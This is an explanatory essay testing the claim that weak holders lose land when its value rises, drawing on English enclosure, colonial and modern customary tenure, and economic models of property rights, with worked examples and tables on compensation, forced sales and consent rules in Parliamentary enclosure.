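# Do weak holders lose their land when it becomes valuable? Enclosure, colonial land loss and modern land deals

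## The claim and how it can be tested

According to a long-standing claim, people who hold land by custom or without firm legal title tend to lose it when it becomes more valuable to stronger parties. These people are weak holders, meaning that they use or own land but have little legal, political or military power to defend it.

Suppose that forty households in a village graze cows on a common, and that the grazing is worth £100 a year to all of them together. A farmer offers the landowner £200 a year for the land if he can fence it and keep the cows out. Fencing would add £100 a year to the value of the land, less the cost of the fence. The landowner could repay every household for its lost grazing and still be better off, but whether he does depends on whether they can refuse. If they can, he has to offer them at least £100 a year in total; otherwise he can keep the whole £200. The claim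 is that holders who cannot refuse will usually end up with less than they had.

A doubled rent is realistic for eighteenth-century England. According to *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures* (Allen, 1982), the conventional wisdom at the time was that enclosure, which replaced shared use and scattered strips with separate private plots, doubled or trebled rents.

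### Custom, common right and registered title

The households in the example have a common right, which in England means a right to certain uses of land that others own or that the village shares. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Land ownership, use and rights* lists five usual kinds: grazing animals, cutting wood or bracken, digging turf or peat for fuel, taking minerals such as sand and stone, and fishing. The lord of the manor normally owned such land, which was not public property. The commoners' rights over it were limited, usually to what a household needed for itself. *Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) explains that these rights came either with land in the common arable fields or with particular cottages, not with living in the village.

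Customary tenure, the broader category, covers any right to land that rests on local custom and recognition instead of a registered title. *Customary tenure* (Alden Wily 2016) describes it as a system in which the community guarantees each member's right. The rules depend on how the land is used, so a family often has its own house plot and fields while the community holds forest, pasture and wetland in common. In Africa most customary land is shared, since permanent cultivation covers only about 7 percent of the area south of the Sahara. Customary law rarely binds anyone outside the community that follows it (Alden Wily 2011, *Customary Land Tenure in the Modern World*), so unless national law backs a boundary, a company from the capital can ignore it even if every neighbour respects it.

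Registered title depends on an official record rather than on the neighbours. Officials survey and map a parcel, give it a unique number, and record its owner and each later transfer under that number. According to Alden Wily, two legal habits developed alongside such registers from the eighteenth century. Lawmakers and judges increasingly treated unrecorded land as unowned. They also required an owner to be either an individual or a recognised body such as a company, so a village could not register a forest it held in common.

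Colonial governments concluded that ownerless land belonged to the crown or the state. The people living on it became "tenants at will on their own lands", as Alden Wily puts it. Many independent states kept some version of the rule. Hennings, writing for the Land Portal, a website on land governance, says Cameroon's 1974 legislation placed all unregistered land, including customary land, under state management and left most Cameroonians with only rights of use. Sources disagree about how far this makes the state an owner. Many publications put the state's share of Cameroon at 97 percent, but the *Review of the legal ownership status of national lands in Cameroon* insists that "national land" is legally distinct from the state's own land. In Gabon, according to *Land Rights in Gabon*, people without title receive compensation only at the state's discretion.

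While land is cheap, a government has little reason to use such a power, and families may farm for generations without it being used against them. Once an investor offers money, officials can lease out the land without consulting the people who live there. This is the most direct legal way that a rise in land value could cause people to lose their land.

Some states have closed that route. Tanzanian officials began issuing eviction orders to villages around 1990 to free land for investors, and in 1992 the government passed a law to protect those orders. Two years later the Court of Appeal ruled that customary rights had the same protection as documented ones, so the state could end them only for a public purpose and with equivalent compensation. Uganda's 1995 constitution vested all land in the citizens, and customary ownership there has legal force without a certificate. *The rise of collective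 land ownership*, published by RICS, the British-based professional body for surveyors, found that in 2018 the laws of 73 out of 100 countries provided for community landholding as a lawful form of property.

A large amount of land is at stake. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a report by the United Nations food agency FAO and its partners ILC and CIRAD, estimates that Indigenous Peoples and other customary holders occupy 5.5 billion hectares, or 42 percent of the world's land. They have documented ownership of 8 percent of the world's land and designated rights of use over another 13 percent. Governments do not recognise their rights over the remaining 21 percent.

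Not all of these people are weak. Only 1 percent of land in sub-Saharan Africa is formally recognized as customary land, yet 26 percent of adults there expect that they could lose land or housing within five years, not far above the world figure of 23 percent, which was 19 percent in 2020. Such surveys are a poor measure of the claim, though, because the most common cause of this insecurity was a shortage of money for things like rent, mortgages and taxes. A customary chief with armed followers or friends in parliament may be a strong holder, and a smallholder with a registered deed may be a weak one. An observer therefore has to judge weakness by what the holder could have done to resist, without looking at the outcome. Otherwise anyone who lost land would count as weak, and the claim would be true by definition.

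### Four events that look alike

A record showing that land passed from a village to a company may describe any of four events.

In a seizure, the stronger party takes the land and gives the holder nothing, or whatever it likes. The Tanzanian eviction orders belong here.

On paper, a forced sale looks the same as a free one, with a signature and a price. But the holder agreed to it to avoid a worse loss. Settlers may have already moved onto the fields, or the government may have made it known that it would take the land anyway. The difference shows only in the circumstances, such as the price of similar land nearby or what happened to neighbours who refused to sell.

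In legal extinction with partial compensation, the law ends the right itself. Under Parliamentary enclosure, an Act of Parliament enclosed an English parish and could override owners who objected. Common rights ended, and their owners received plots of private land in exchange. A tenant whose grazing right came with a rented cottage did not own that right, so the landlord received the compensation. Legislators can also end rights by setting a deadline for registering them. The Commons Registration Act of 1965 gave commoners in England and Wales three years to register, after which the law deemed unregistered rights lost (Foundation for Common Land, *The Commons Registration Act 1965*).

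In the last case, a free sale at a gain, the holder could have kept the land but preferred the money. Rabah Arezki, Klaus Deininger and Harris Selod describe a similar arrangement in the IMF magazine Finance & Development (2012), in which efficient farm management companies in Argentina can lease land from farmers for more than the farmers could earn by cultivating it themselves. If every family in a district gave up its land on such terms, the district would be evidence against the claim.

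A payment should be compared with both the land's value to its old holders (*v*) and its value to its new ones (*w*). For a payment *p*, the old holders' share of the gain is (*p* − *v*) / (*w* − *v*). In the village example, *v* is £100 and *w* is £200. A payment of £150 gives the households half the gain, £100 leaves them no better or worse off, and £60 makes them poorer, though the landowner could still say he compensated them.

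### Other explanations for the same losses

Conquest and disease can cost people their land whatever it is worth. An army may seize land that nobody has tried to buy, and an epidemic may leave too few survivors to hold it. If either caused the loss, people would have lost the land at about the same time even if its value had not risen, and the newcomers would have taken poor land about as readily as good. Dates and prices can sometimes settle whether rising value mattered, although valuable land is also a reason to conquer.

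Debt is harder to separate out. A family that has borrowed against its farm can lose it after a bad harvest or a fall in crop prices, often when land prices are also falling. Title may even increase this risk. The economist Hernando de Soto argued in 2000 that the poor should register their plots to turn them into capital, but when a plot secures a loan, the lender can take it if the borrower defaults.

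Population growth makes land scarcer and so more valuable, and it also divides each family's holding among more heirs until some of them sell up or leave. Scarcity tends to push customary rules towards individual rights as well, and the economist Harold Demsetz built a general theory of property on that kind of change. Population growth could therefore cause both the rise in value and the loss of land. The identity of the new holders helps to distinguish this explanation from the claim, since relatives and neighbours suggest population pressure, while outsiders with influence at court or in the capital fit the claim better.

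Ideology is another possible explanation. In the 1600s the English lawyer Sir John Davies argued that Irish custom could not amount to property, partly because the Irish elected the heirs to land while the English passed it to the eldest son. Officials who sincerely think shared ownership is backward will abolish it on poor land as well as good. Alden Wily argues instead that colonial governments denied local tenure because they needed to legitimise the extraction of resources, which would mean that the land's value drove the ideology. Evidence that officials also abolished customs on worthless land would count against her view.

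The explanation most favourable to the new owners is that the change made the land more productive and that the old holders shared in the proceeds. McCloskey (1972), in *The Enclosure of Open Fields*, reasons that where people have clear rights and are free to exchange them, voluntary deals will transfer the rights to those who value them most, and both sides of each deal will gain. Rents might then have risen after enclosure simply because farming improved.

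Allen tested whether higher rents meant that land produced more or that landlords were taking a larger share of what it already produced. He took 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had described in the late 1760s, subtracted the cost of everything except land from each farm's revenue, and compared the remainder with the rent and taxes the farmer paid. The farmer had £0.24 an acre left over on enclosed farms and £1.22 on open-field farms, so a landlord who ended the old leases on an open-field farm could more than double the rent without any improvement in the farming. Allen concluded that enclosure had shifted a great deal of income from farmers to landowners and had not made arable farming more efficient. However, only 27 of the farms were fully open, and none lay on the heaviest clays, where enclosure could have brought better drainage or a switch to pasture.

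Later work found larger gains in output. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022), a digest of research by Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, reports that by 1830 Parliamentary enclosure had raised crop yields by 45 percent on average. It had also raised the Gini coefficient of landholding, a measure of inequality from 0 (all hold the same) to 1 (one holder has everything), by 30 percent. Output and inequality can therefore rise together, and a rise in yields does not show whether the old holders shared in the gain.

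### The cases that leave no record

People who lose land petition, sue, riot and emigrate, leaving records that historians read, while people who keep their land mostly leave no such records. Suppose that land rises in value in 100 districts and weak holders lose it in 20. A historian who studies dispossession will examine those 20, find a rise in value in every one, and conclude that rising value causes weak holders to lose their land, even though weak holders kept it in the other 80. If weak holders also lost their land in 20 of every 100 districts where prices stayed flat, the rise in value would explain none of the losses.

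A fair test therefore requires cases where land rose in value and its holders kept it, and cases where holders lost land that had not risen in value. It also requires some stronger holders for comparison, because if a railway takes land from dukes and cottagers on equal terms, the cottagers' loss cannot be attributed to their weakness. Historians seldom find such comparisons ready-made. McCloskey notes that nobody in England in 1760 exempted a group of typical villages from enclosure to serve as a control. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer approximated a control group by comparing parishes that Parliament enclosed with parishes that it did not. They used the success or failure of petitions in nearby parishes to allow for the likelihood that petitioning villages had differed from the start.

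The same difficulty affects research on large-scale land acquisition, meaning the purchase, lease or concession of a large area, usually at least 200 hectares. Arezki and his co-authors found that countries with weak protection of land rights attracted the most projects, which is the modern form of the claim. This surprised them, since investors are supposed to want secure property, and they suggested that weak protection lets investors obtain land quickly and cheaply. But their data came from press reports that the campaign group GRAIN had gathered over eleven months in 2008 and 2009. Although they checked these against World Bank information for some countries, reporters are more likely to notice a contested deal than a quiet one. Their count of projects per country also does not measure what happened to the people on the land.

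Lists of deals also leave out those that collapsed. *State Property vs. Customary Property* (Dolcerocca) describes a foreign company that cancelled a large farming investment near Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso, in 1999 because the land it meant to buy or rent was subject to competing customary claims. In this case unclear title kept the buyer away, though it is usually seen as a major disadvantage for weak holders.

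Five questions help to separate the claim from its rivals in any particular case.

1. *What raised the value, and when?* A rise that nobody expected until after the transfer cannot have caused it. Today's causes include spreading cities, new transport links, mining, industrial farming and, as FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026) points out, climate projects such as biofuels and carbon offsets.
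2. *Who decided?* The holders themselves, their chiefs, a majority of landowners, a court or a distant government may have had the last word, and a chief's signature is poor evidence that the families farming the land agreed.
3. *What did the holders receive?* The answer should cover land as well as money, say who collected it, and compare it with both the old value and the new.
4. *Who lost?* A village is rarely a single holder. In Shaw-Taylor's case studies, mainly from the south-east Midlands, 85 percent of farm labourers in the late eighteenth century had no access to common land, and so had no common right for enclosure to take. That does not settle whether their parents or grandparents had one.
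5. *What can the evidence not show?* For recent deals the gaps begin with who held the land. FAO, ILC and CIRAD report that 105 countries averaged 16 points out of 100 in 2022 for the availability of land tenure data, and that 59 of them had no robust system for collecting and publishing it. In older cases a deed or an enclosure award often survives, but it seldom names people who used the land by unwritten permission.

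## Economic models of rising value and weak rights

A well-known economic theory of property seems at first to contradict the claim that weak holders lose their land when it becomes valuable. Demsetz (1967) argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that rights to a resource become firmer when its value rises enough to repay the cost of defining and guarding them. He starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that the person causing them has no reason to take into account. Where anyone may hunt, each beaver killed leaves fewer for other hunters, and nobody gains by sparing a breeding pair that the next hunter will take. While people hunt only for food and their own clothing, the loss is too small to be worth preventing. Once traders pay well for furs, hunters kill more, the loss grows, and boundaries become worth the cost of setting and guarding them.

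### Firmer rights, but whose?

Demsetz took his main evidence from the Montagnais, who hunted around Quebec. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock had found no sign of private hunting land in Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s. By the early eighteenth century families near Quebec were hunting in separate territories, and an account from 1723 describes them marking trees with their crests to keep others out. The oldest and most complete territories lay near the early centres of the fur trade. No such territories developed on the southwestern plains, where the animals had little commercial value and wandered too far to be kept within a boundary.

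In this case the families who hunted the land before the fur trade also held the firmer rights afterwards, but the theory does not require that. In his general account, Demsetz supposes that private titles go to existing individuals "randomly", and asks how efficiently the new owners will use the land. He had already argued that if people can trade rights without cost, resources end up in much the same use whoever owns them at the start. In his example of slavery, an employer has to pay for a man's labour if the law gives the man the right to his own freedom, and the man has to buy his freedom if the law gives the employer title to him. Either way, Demsetz writes, someone takes the cost into account, "although wealth is distributed differently in the two cases".

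That difference matters most for weak holders. If a company fences and registers a forest that forty families used to share, the families lose it, but rights to the forest have become firmer, as Demsetz would expect. His theory is therefore compatible with the claim that weak holders lose their land when it becomes valuable.

Other economists have questioned the cost side. *The Rhino's Horn* (Douglas Allen, 2002; not the Allen who studied English farm rents) brings several of their arguments together. Barry Field pointed out that a rise in a resource's value attracts encroachers, so the owner has to spend more to keep them out as effectively as before. Yoram Barzel added that thieves can choose their methods just as owners can, so the cost of guarding something may grow faster than its value. For example, the American bison's value rose throughout the nineteenth century, but rights to it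 weakened from common property to a free-for-all because ownership became more costly to establish.

Demsetz's defenders can reply that the bison fit his theory, since he always said that rights depend on cost as well as value. Allen takes this view of many supposed counterexamples. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless a historian can measure the cost of surveying, fencing and policing separately from the outcome. Demsetz also allowed for a community's taste for private or state ownership, which makes the theory even harder to refute. The clearest contradiction would be land that rose in value and became no harder to guard, while everyone's rights to it became vaguer.

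### When the stronger party buys and when it takes

In *Raid or Trade*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) took up the question that Demsetz left open, for land that both Native Americans and settlers claimed. They adapted the theory of lawsuits, in which each side compares the cost of a trial with what it could get by settling. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, each party first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they either exchange the land peacefully or fight over it. According to an article in The American Conservative, raids are more likely when fighting is easier, for instance because of better weapons, while trade is more likely when neighbouring tribes recognise clear land rights, which makes bargaining easier.

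Suppose a piece of land is worth 60 to its holder and 200 to a buyer. A sale creates a gain of 140. If they split the gain evenly, the price is 130 and each is 70 better off.

Now suppose the buyer could take the land by force at a cost of 40. He would be left with 160, more than the 70 he keeps after paying 130, so his threat is credible and he will pay no more than 40. The holder accepts because refusing would mean losing the land and getting nothing. In this forced sale, the holder gives up land worth 60 for 40 and is 20 worse off. The holder's share of the gain is (40 − 60) / (200 − 60), or minus one-seventh.

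The holder would get at most 40. If the holder would also lose 10 in a fight, through burned crops and injuries, a sale saves the two sides 50 in total. If they split that saving evenly, each would be 25 better off than in a fight, and the price would be only 15.

If taking the land would cost the buyer less than 60, which is what the land is worth to the holder, the holder loses by the sale. If it would cost between 60 and 130, the holder gains, but gets less than half of the total gain. Above 130 the threat makes no difference, because the buyer does better to pay the even-split price of 130 than to fight. So a holder weaker than the buyer can still come out ahead, as long as taking the land would cost the buyer more than the land is worth to the holder.

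Suppose the holder's own use of the land is always worth 60. The claim about rising value follows if the cost of taking the land stays at 40. Outsiders leave the land alone while it is worth only 30 to them, but at 100 they want it, and the holder loses 20. But the cost of taking may well rise with the land's value. The holder can use the extra income to pay for guards, guns and lawyers, and may gain allies who want a share. The table compares a fixed cost with one that is always 40 percent of the land's value to the buyer.

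| Land's value to buyer | Even-split price | Price if taking costs 40 | Holder's gain or loss | Price if taking costs 40% of value | Holder's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 40 | −20 | 40 | −20 |
| 200 | 130 | 40 | −20 | 80 | +20 |
| 400 | 230 | 40 | −20 | 160 | +100 |

With the rising cost, a moderate increase in value hurts the holder and a large one helps. The cost can also fall as value rises, since a new road that brings buyers can also bring police and soldiers. If the cost fell to 20 when the land became worth 200, the holder would lose 40. So the claim also assumes that holders' power to resist doesn't keep up with the price of their land.

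Competition between buyers would help the holder as well. If a second buyer with his own armed men would pay 150, the first can no longer count on getting the land for 40. A government that claims pre-emption, the right to be the only lawful buyer, removes that protection even if it never threatens anyone.

### Why the two sides sometimes fight

In the example, any price between 0 and 40 leaves both sides better off than fighting, so fighting needs a separate explanation.

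A deal can fail because one side misjudges the other's strength. Suppose the buyer offers 35, but the holder believes that taking the land by force would cost the buyer 150. The holder thinks the offer is a bluff, turns it down and asks for 130. The buyer then attacks, which costs him 40 instead of 35, and the holder gets nothing. Both would have accepted the deal if they had agreed on the cost of an attack.

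A deal can also fail because one side cannot commit to it. The buyer may promise to stop at the river, but a strip on the near bank gives him a place for a fort and makes the rest cheaper to take. Holders who foresee this may fight for the strip while they still can, even if they are offered a good price. A chief may also be unable to bind his people. If four chiefs each have a claim and each wants 35, the buyer has to pay 140 for land he could seize for 40. The American Conservative makes a similar point about the Plains, where people followed the bison herds, tribes found it hard to enforce claims to particular land, and trading cost more.

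The third explanation is that somebody else pays for the fighting. Suppose fighting costs 40 and negotiating a treaty costs 15. A settler who bears the full cost himself prefers a treaty as long as the payment to the holder is below 25. If taxpayers elsewhere cover 30 of the 40, taking the land costs him only 10, which is less than negotiating a treaty would cost even if the holder asked for nothing. He also gains from taking land worth as little as 11 to him, although the country as a whole spends 40 to get it.

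Treaties outnumbered battles until about 1830, and battles later outnumbered treaties. Anderson and McChesney attributed much of this change to the standing army that the United States formed during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, they estimated that the army added almost 12 battles a year, after allowing for population and newly settled land. The American Conservative adds that officers' careers and budgets came to depend on continued fighting. Some of the causation could run the other way, though, since a government that expects frontier wars has reason to keep a larger army.

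The larger difficulty is that a count of treaties and battles treats a sale at 130 the same as a sale at 40. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) object that earlier models made settlers choose between free exchange and total war, when most dealings involved coercion. In their model, the settler can use violence to pay less for land in later exchanges. On this view, raids and trades support each other, and a few well-known attacks could lower the price in dozens of peaceful treaties.

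Prices are a better test of the model than counts. If the threat of force sets the price, good and poor land should fetch about the same where holders are equally weak, and the price should be higher where they are better armed or harder to reach. It would count against the model if stronger parties paid close to full value for land they could easily have taken, or if raids became more common as raiders bore more of the cost themselves.

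### More output and poorer labourers

Holders can lose without force when land is put to better use. The economists Cohen and Weitzman (1975) built a model of English enclosure in which a change in the rules is enough to make them lose. They wanted to restate in modern terms Karl Marx's view that enclosure made farming more productive and farm workers poorer.

In this simplified model of an open-field village, anyone willing to work can join and take an equal share of the produce, subject to customary dues that the lord cannot raise. People move between villages until labourers get the same everywhere. After enclosure, an owner decides who works the land and hires another worker only if the extra output is worth at least the wage.

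Their numerical example has five labourers and two villages, A and B. Village A is more productive with few workers but becomes crowded sooner. With open access, three labourers settle in A and produce 18, while two settle in B and produce 12, so each gets 6. This is wasteful because the third worker adds only 2 to A's output but would add 4.5 to B's. Private owners hire according to what each worker adds, so two labourers work in A and three in B, and total output rises from 30 to 32.5.

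But the wage now equals what a little extra labour would add, which is 4 in both villages. Each labourer's income falls by a third, while output per head rises from 6 to 6.5. The owners collect the remaining 12.5, which is more than the gain in output.

Cohen and Weitzman prove that labourers lose in every version of the model in which each extra worker adds to a village's output, but less than the one before. Suppose that wages did not fall. An owner stops hiring when the last worker adds just his wage, and the average worker is then still producing more than the wage. So every village would employ fewer people and grow less than before. But that smaller harvest would have to feed all the labourers, including any now working outside farming, at least as well as the larger one did, which is impossible. If owners spend their rents on local goods and services, wages fall by less, but they still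 fall. In the example, if owners spent all their rents that way, the wage would settle at about 5.2.

The example also shows that the labourers lose because of who receives the title, which Demsetz left out. If the same enclosure had given each of the five labourers a fifth of the land, each would have earned a wage of 4 and rent of 2.5, or 6.5 in all. Everyone would have gained, and production would have been just as efficient.

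Cohen and Weitzman's result assumes that farming methods stay the same and that any newcomer can share in the village land. If enclosure brought crops or tools that made each worker more valuable, wages could rise. Shaw-Taylor found that most labourers in the villages he studied had no common right in the late eighteenth century, which suggests that by then many had no such share to lose, although people evicted elsewhere could still compete with them for work. Cohen and Weitzman apply the model mainly to enclosures between the mid-fifteenth and mid-eighteenth centuries, and regard many later ones as legal confirmation of changes that had already happened.

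Cohen and Weitzman also argue that the land became more valuable because lords began to want something different from it. A lord who had valued land for the tenants and soldiers it supported began to value it for its income, and the same fields became worth more to him cleared of people and let at a full rent. Cohen and Weitzman found that between 1450 and 1550 wool had if anything become cheaper relative to grain, whereas many historians had explained Tudor enclosure by a rising price of wool, which made sheep more profitable than corn. But they take the lords' change of attitude as given. Without separate evidence of it, such as letters or estate accounts, the desire for profit could explain any enclosure after the fact.

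They list ten effects of enclosing a village, including higher rents, fewer workers on the enclosed land, more crowding in other villages and lower living standards for labourers. They warn that finding these effects would not confirm the model, because population and technology were changing at the same time. The absence of these effects would be more informative. An enclosed village that kept all its workers without changing its methods would directly contradict the model, as would a rise in labourers' wages caused by enclosure.

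### Keeping an asset cheap

In the models so far, the holders wait for the stronger party to act. Douglas Allen argues that an owner can benefit from making the asset less valuable beforehand.

In Allen's model, a thief who makes more effort is more likely to succeed, but each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The thief stops when another unit would cost more than it is likely to bring in, and so works harder for a more valuable prize. In the simplest case, value runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of theft equals the value. An owner with an asset worth 0.8 keeps it one time in five, so he can expect 0.16. If he reduces its value to 0.5, he keeps it half the time and can expect 0.25. Above 0.5, any increase in value raises the risk of theft so much that he can expect to keep less.

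Allen's leading example is the rhinoceros. Poachers want only the horn, while African governments value the living animal for tourism and conservation. Sawing off the horn every 18 to 24 months therefore removes most of what attracts poachers but little of what governments value. Allen cites a report that Zimbabwe had lost no rhino to poachers since early 1994, compared with at least one every five days in 1992, though he notes that biologists disagreed about how well dehorning works. *African Rhino Conservation and the Interacting Influences of Property, Prices, and Policy* ('t Sas-Rolfes and Emslie, 2024) reports that illegal killing for horn still threatens wild rhinos.

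Allen extends the idea, more speculatively, to territory. He suggests that Britain sent convicts to Australia partly to make it less attractive to the French, who would have had to deal with the prisoners after a conquest. In 1837 the Home Office put the yearly cost of transportation at £439,000, against £435,000 for keeping the same prisoners in Britain. These figures show that transportation didn't save money as a prison system, but not that ministers had France in mind.

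The argument works only if the thief values some part of the asset more than the owner does, the two cannot trade, nobody else can protect the asset at reasonable cost, and the owner cannot divide it into smaller pieces worth guarding. Land often fails the second condition, because a stronger party can usually buy it, even if only at a forced price. The model fits better where no one has the authority to sell, or where a buyer cannot trust any seller's title. Holders in that position would have reason to leave minerals unsurveyed, oppose a new road, or grow crops that only they want.

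Cases where weak holders made their land visibly more valuable while outsiders wanted it, and still kept it, would be evidence against Allen. Economists have since built models in which this happens. If an owner and an encroacher expect to deal with each other for years and can share what the land produces, the owner may do better by investing more, because a larger output gives the encroacher a reason to cooperate.

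## How English commons were enclosed and when

When Parliament passed an Act to enclose the Bedfordshire village of Henlow in 1795, about 2,000 of its 2,450 acres were still open. In *The English Peasantry and the Enclosure of Common Fields*, Slater (1907) picked this Act at random from more than 2,500 of the same type and described how such a parish would have worked.

The cottages had small gardens and paddocks around them, and beyond these were three or four very large arable fields without hedges. A farmer with 20 acres of arable had about thirty strips, each of half an acre to an acre, scattered over all the fields. In a typical year he had about five acres of wheat, five of barley, five of peas or beans and five lying fallow. The village's animals grazed the fallow all year and the other fields after the harvest. Pegs or stones marked each farmer's small hay plots in the meadows by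 the river, and the animals grazed there too once the hay was cut.

The poorest land, called the waste, was pasture all year round and supplied the commoners' turf, gorse and bracken. A statute of 1235 obliged the lord of the manor to leave enough of the waste for his tenants. Poorer families also settled on it. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) mentions a part of the country where a squatter could stay if he built his cottage in one night and had smoke coming out of the chimney by morning.

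Farmers could not choose their own crops, because a jury of the manor court decided what to sow in each field and when to let the animals in. Until 1773 any change to the system needed everybody's agreement. An Act of that year let three-quarters of the occupiers, by both number and value, change the rotation if the owner and the holder of the tithes agreed.

Few parishes were still as open as Henlow. In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) think Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire was more typical. Three large farms there had been gradually hedging in their land. By 1838 one of them had enclosed 72 percent of its land and held the rest as strips in the open fields or claims on the commons.

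### Tudor laws against enclosure

The historian J. R. Wordie estimated that 45 percent of England was already enclosed by 1500, and that landowners enclosed only 2 percent more in the sixteenth century and 24 percent in the seventeenth (discussed in Turner 1986, *Parliamentary Enclosures*). The seventeenth-century figure is unreliable because Wordie could account for only three-quarters of the country's land and assigned the missing quarter to that century, which has the poorest records.

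The 2 percent caused great alarm. Critics accused landlords of evicting ploughmen and turning cornfields into sheep pasture, although Cohen and Weitzman found that wool prices were not rising relative to grain prices. Tudor governments wanted to keep ploughmen on the land to grow the country's food and serve in its armies. In 1489 Parliament ordered owners to maintain farmhouses that had at least 20 acres of ploughland. It passed nine more tillage Acts by the end of the sixteenth century, which suggests that landlords often ignored them. Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, sent commissioners round the counties in 1517 to list recent enclosures, and Edward VI's government tried again in 1548. According to *Parliamentary Enclosure, Property, Population, and the Decline of Classical Republicanism* (Thompson, 2008), a royal proclamation of 1526 probably ordered the destruction of every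 unlawful enclosure since 1485.

Eighteenth-century writers who opposed enclosure, such as the minister Richard Price, praised these laws and wanted similar ones, but by then Parliament was helping landowners to enclose.

### How small owners lost their veto

Landowners could always enclose a parish without Parliament if they all agreed. This was easy in a village with one or two owners and hard in one with fifty, because a single refusal could stop a complete enclosure. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, James Robinson explains that people with poorly documented rights in the commons refused because they expected to lose out. They were weak holders by most measures, but the unanimity rule gave them bargaining power.

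An Act of Parliament could override them. Robinson dates this procedure to 1750, but Parliament passed its first enclosure Act in 1604, when the parish of Radipole in Dorset wanted a burial ground. From the middle of the eighteenth century, landowners regularly used such Acts to enclose whole parishes.

The process began with a petition, which could need only one signature. In 1772 the House of Commons took nineteen days to deal with Lord Carbery's petition to enclose 1,200 acres at Laxton, in Northamptonshire. More often the large owners settled the main points among themselves, hired an attorney to draft a Bill and then called a meeting or took the petition round for signatures. Arthur Young, who generally favoured enclosure, described this as normal practice.

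Until 1774, the promoters of an enclosure did not have to tell their neighbours about it. That year the House of Commons ordered them to post a notice on the church door on three Sundays in August or September, because people had often heard of a plan to enclose their own land only when it was nearly complete.

The Bill came with a consent document that listed every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether the owner consented, dissented or was neutral. Tenants were not listed, even if their cottages carried a grazing right. A signature was also weak evidence of agreement. In 1768 some owners at Winfrith Newburgh in Dorset told Parliament that they had signed because of threats and wanted to withdraw their consent, but Parliament did not let them. Opposition also made a Bill more expensive, which discouraged small owners from objecting.

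### Counting consent by value

Parliament had no official figure for how much consent an enclosure Bill needed until 1836, when a general Act set it at two-thirds. A Commons committee reported in 1800 that some Bills had needed three-quarters and others four-fifths. As Hammond and Hammond point out, these were shares of the property, not of the number of owners. Committees might measure the property in acres, annual value, land tax or poor rate.

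Parliament sometimes accepted a lower level of consent. At Cartmel in Lancashire in 1796, a Bill passed with the support of owners whose property was assessed at just under £110 out of £150, or 73 percent. At Histon and Impington in 1801, owners of 72 percent of the land consented, and the Commons sent the Bill back to the committee. The committee then measured consent by land tax, which gave only 62 percent, and the House seems to have been satisfied.

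An invented parish has 1,200 acres of open fields and common, and every acre is worth £1 a year. The lord of the manor owns 500 acres, a second landowner 250 and a third 150. Sixty small owners have 5 acres each, and forty labourers rent cottages that carry the right to graze a cow. The three large owners want to enclose, and all sixty small owners are against it. The lord also has a 400-acre park in the parish, which he enclosed long ago.

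| How to count | In favour | Total | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of owners | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| By value of the land to be enclosed | £900 | £1,200 | 75% |
| By value, with the lord's park | £1,300 | £1,600 | 81% |

If the committee asks for three-quarters, the three large owners do not need anybody else. If it asks for four-fifths of the open land, they need another £60, so they must win over or buy out twelve of the sixty. If it lets the lord count his park, which the enclosure would not affect, they again need nobody else. The forty tenants do not count under any method.

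Under the 1773 Act, the same three owners could not have changed the crop rotation if the sixty farmed their own land, because that Act also required the consent of three-quarters of the occupiers by number. Changing the crops grown in the open fields therefore took wider agreement than enclosing them.

The sixty would still receive private plots, but they could no longer ask for anything more in return for agreeing.

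### The members of Parliament who decided

After its second reading, a Bill went to a committee of MPs. The MP in charge of the Bill chose some of the committee, and the MPs for the county and neighbouring counties made up the rest. A Commons inquiry in 1825 found that these had generally been the members with the greatest interest in the result. In 1782 Parliament had barred its members from holding government contracts, but it still let them judge enclosures from which they stood to gain.

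The committee checked the Bill against Parliament's standing orders, and the House usually followed its advice. Thompson counts 566 failed Bills and 1,916 Acts between 1760 and 1800, a failure rate of 23 percent, almost the same as for other legislation. Procedural mistakes were a common cause of failure, and promoters could try again. In 1767 farmers from Stanwell in Middlesex celebrated in Pall Mall because the Commons had rejected the Bill to enclose their common, but a later Bill succeeded.

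King's Sedgmoor, a marshy pasture of 18,000 acres in Somerset, shows how little the number of objectors mattered. In 1775 its commoners told Parliament that 749 people had signed against enclosure and only 213 for it. George Selwyn, who chaired the committee considering the Bill, wrote in private letters that the scheme would rescue his friend Lord Bolingbroke from his debts, and that he had expected the committee to be "a matter of form only". The committee reported in favour, but the House rejected the Bill by 59 votes to 35 because it differed on about twenty points from the version the promoters had shown the owners. Selwyn thought it would still have passed if Bolingbroke's friends had turned up to vote.

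Landowners dominated both Houses of Parliament. A law of 1710 required borough MPs to own land worth at least £300 a year and county MPs to own more, although several famous politicians got round it with fictitious estates. In the counties, men with freehold land worth 40 shillings a year could vote. The boroughs had many different rules, which Hammond and Hammond (1912), *The Village Labourer, 1760–1832*, covers in a chapter that the 1920 edition omits. At Downton the vote came with 100 particular properties, and Lord Radnor held 99 of them. In 1793 a reform society told the Commons that 154 people chose or recommended 307 of its members, more than half the House. The society had a reason to count generously, but other evidence points the same way. Heldring and colleagues report that fewer than one person in ten had the vote, that about 85 percent of elections were uncontested, and that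 the average MP represented 387 parishes. So even a small freeholder with the vote might rarely get a chance to use it against an MP who had enclosed his village.

### Claims, awards and appeals

An enclosure Act named a surveyor and the commissioners, usually three, who would divide the land. The promoters had normally chosen them before the Bill reached Parliament. Sir John Sinclair, who campaigned for a general enclosure law in 1796, had 1,800 Acts examined. He concluded that the lord of the manor would usually appoint one commissioner, the tithe-owner another, and the majority of owners by value the third. Tithes were a tenth of the farm produce, originally due to the church but by then often in private hands.

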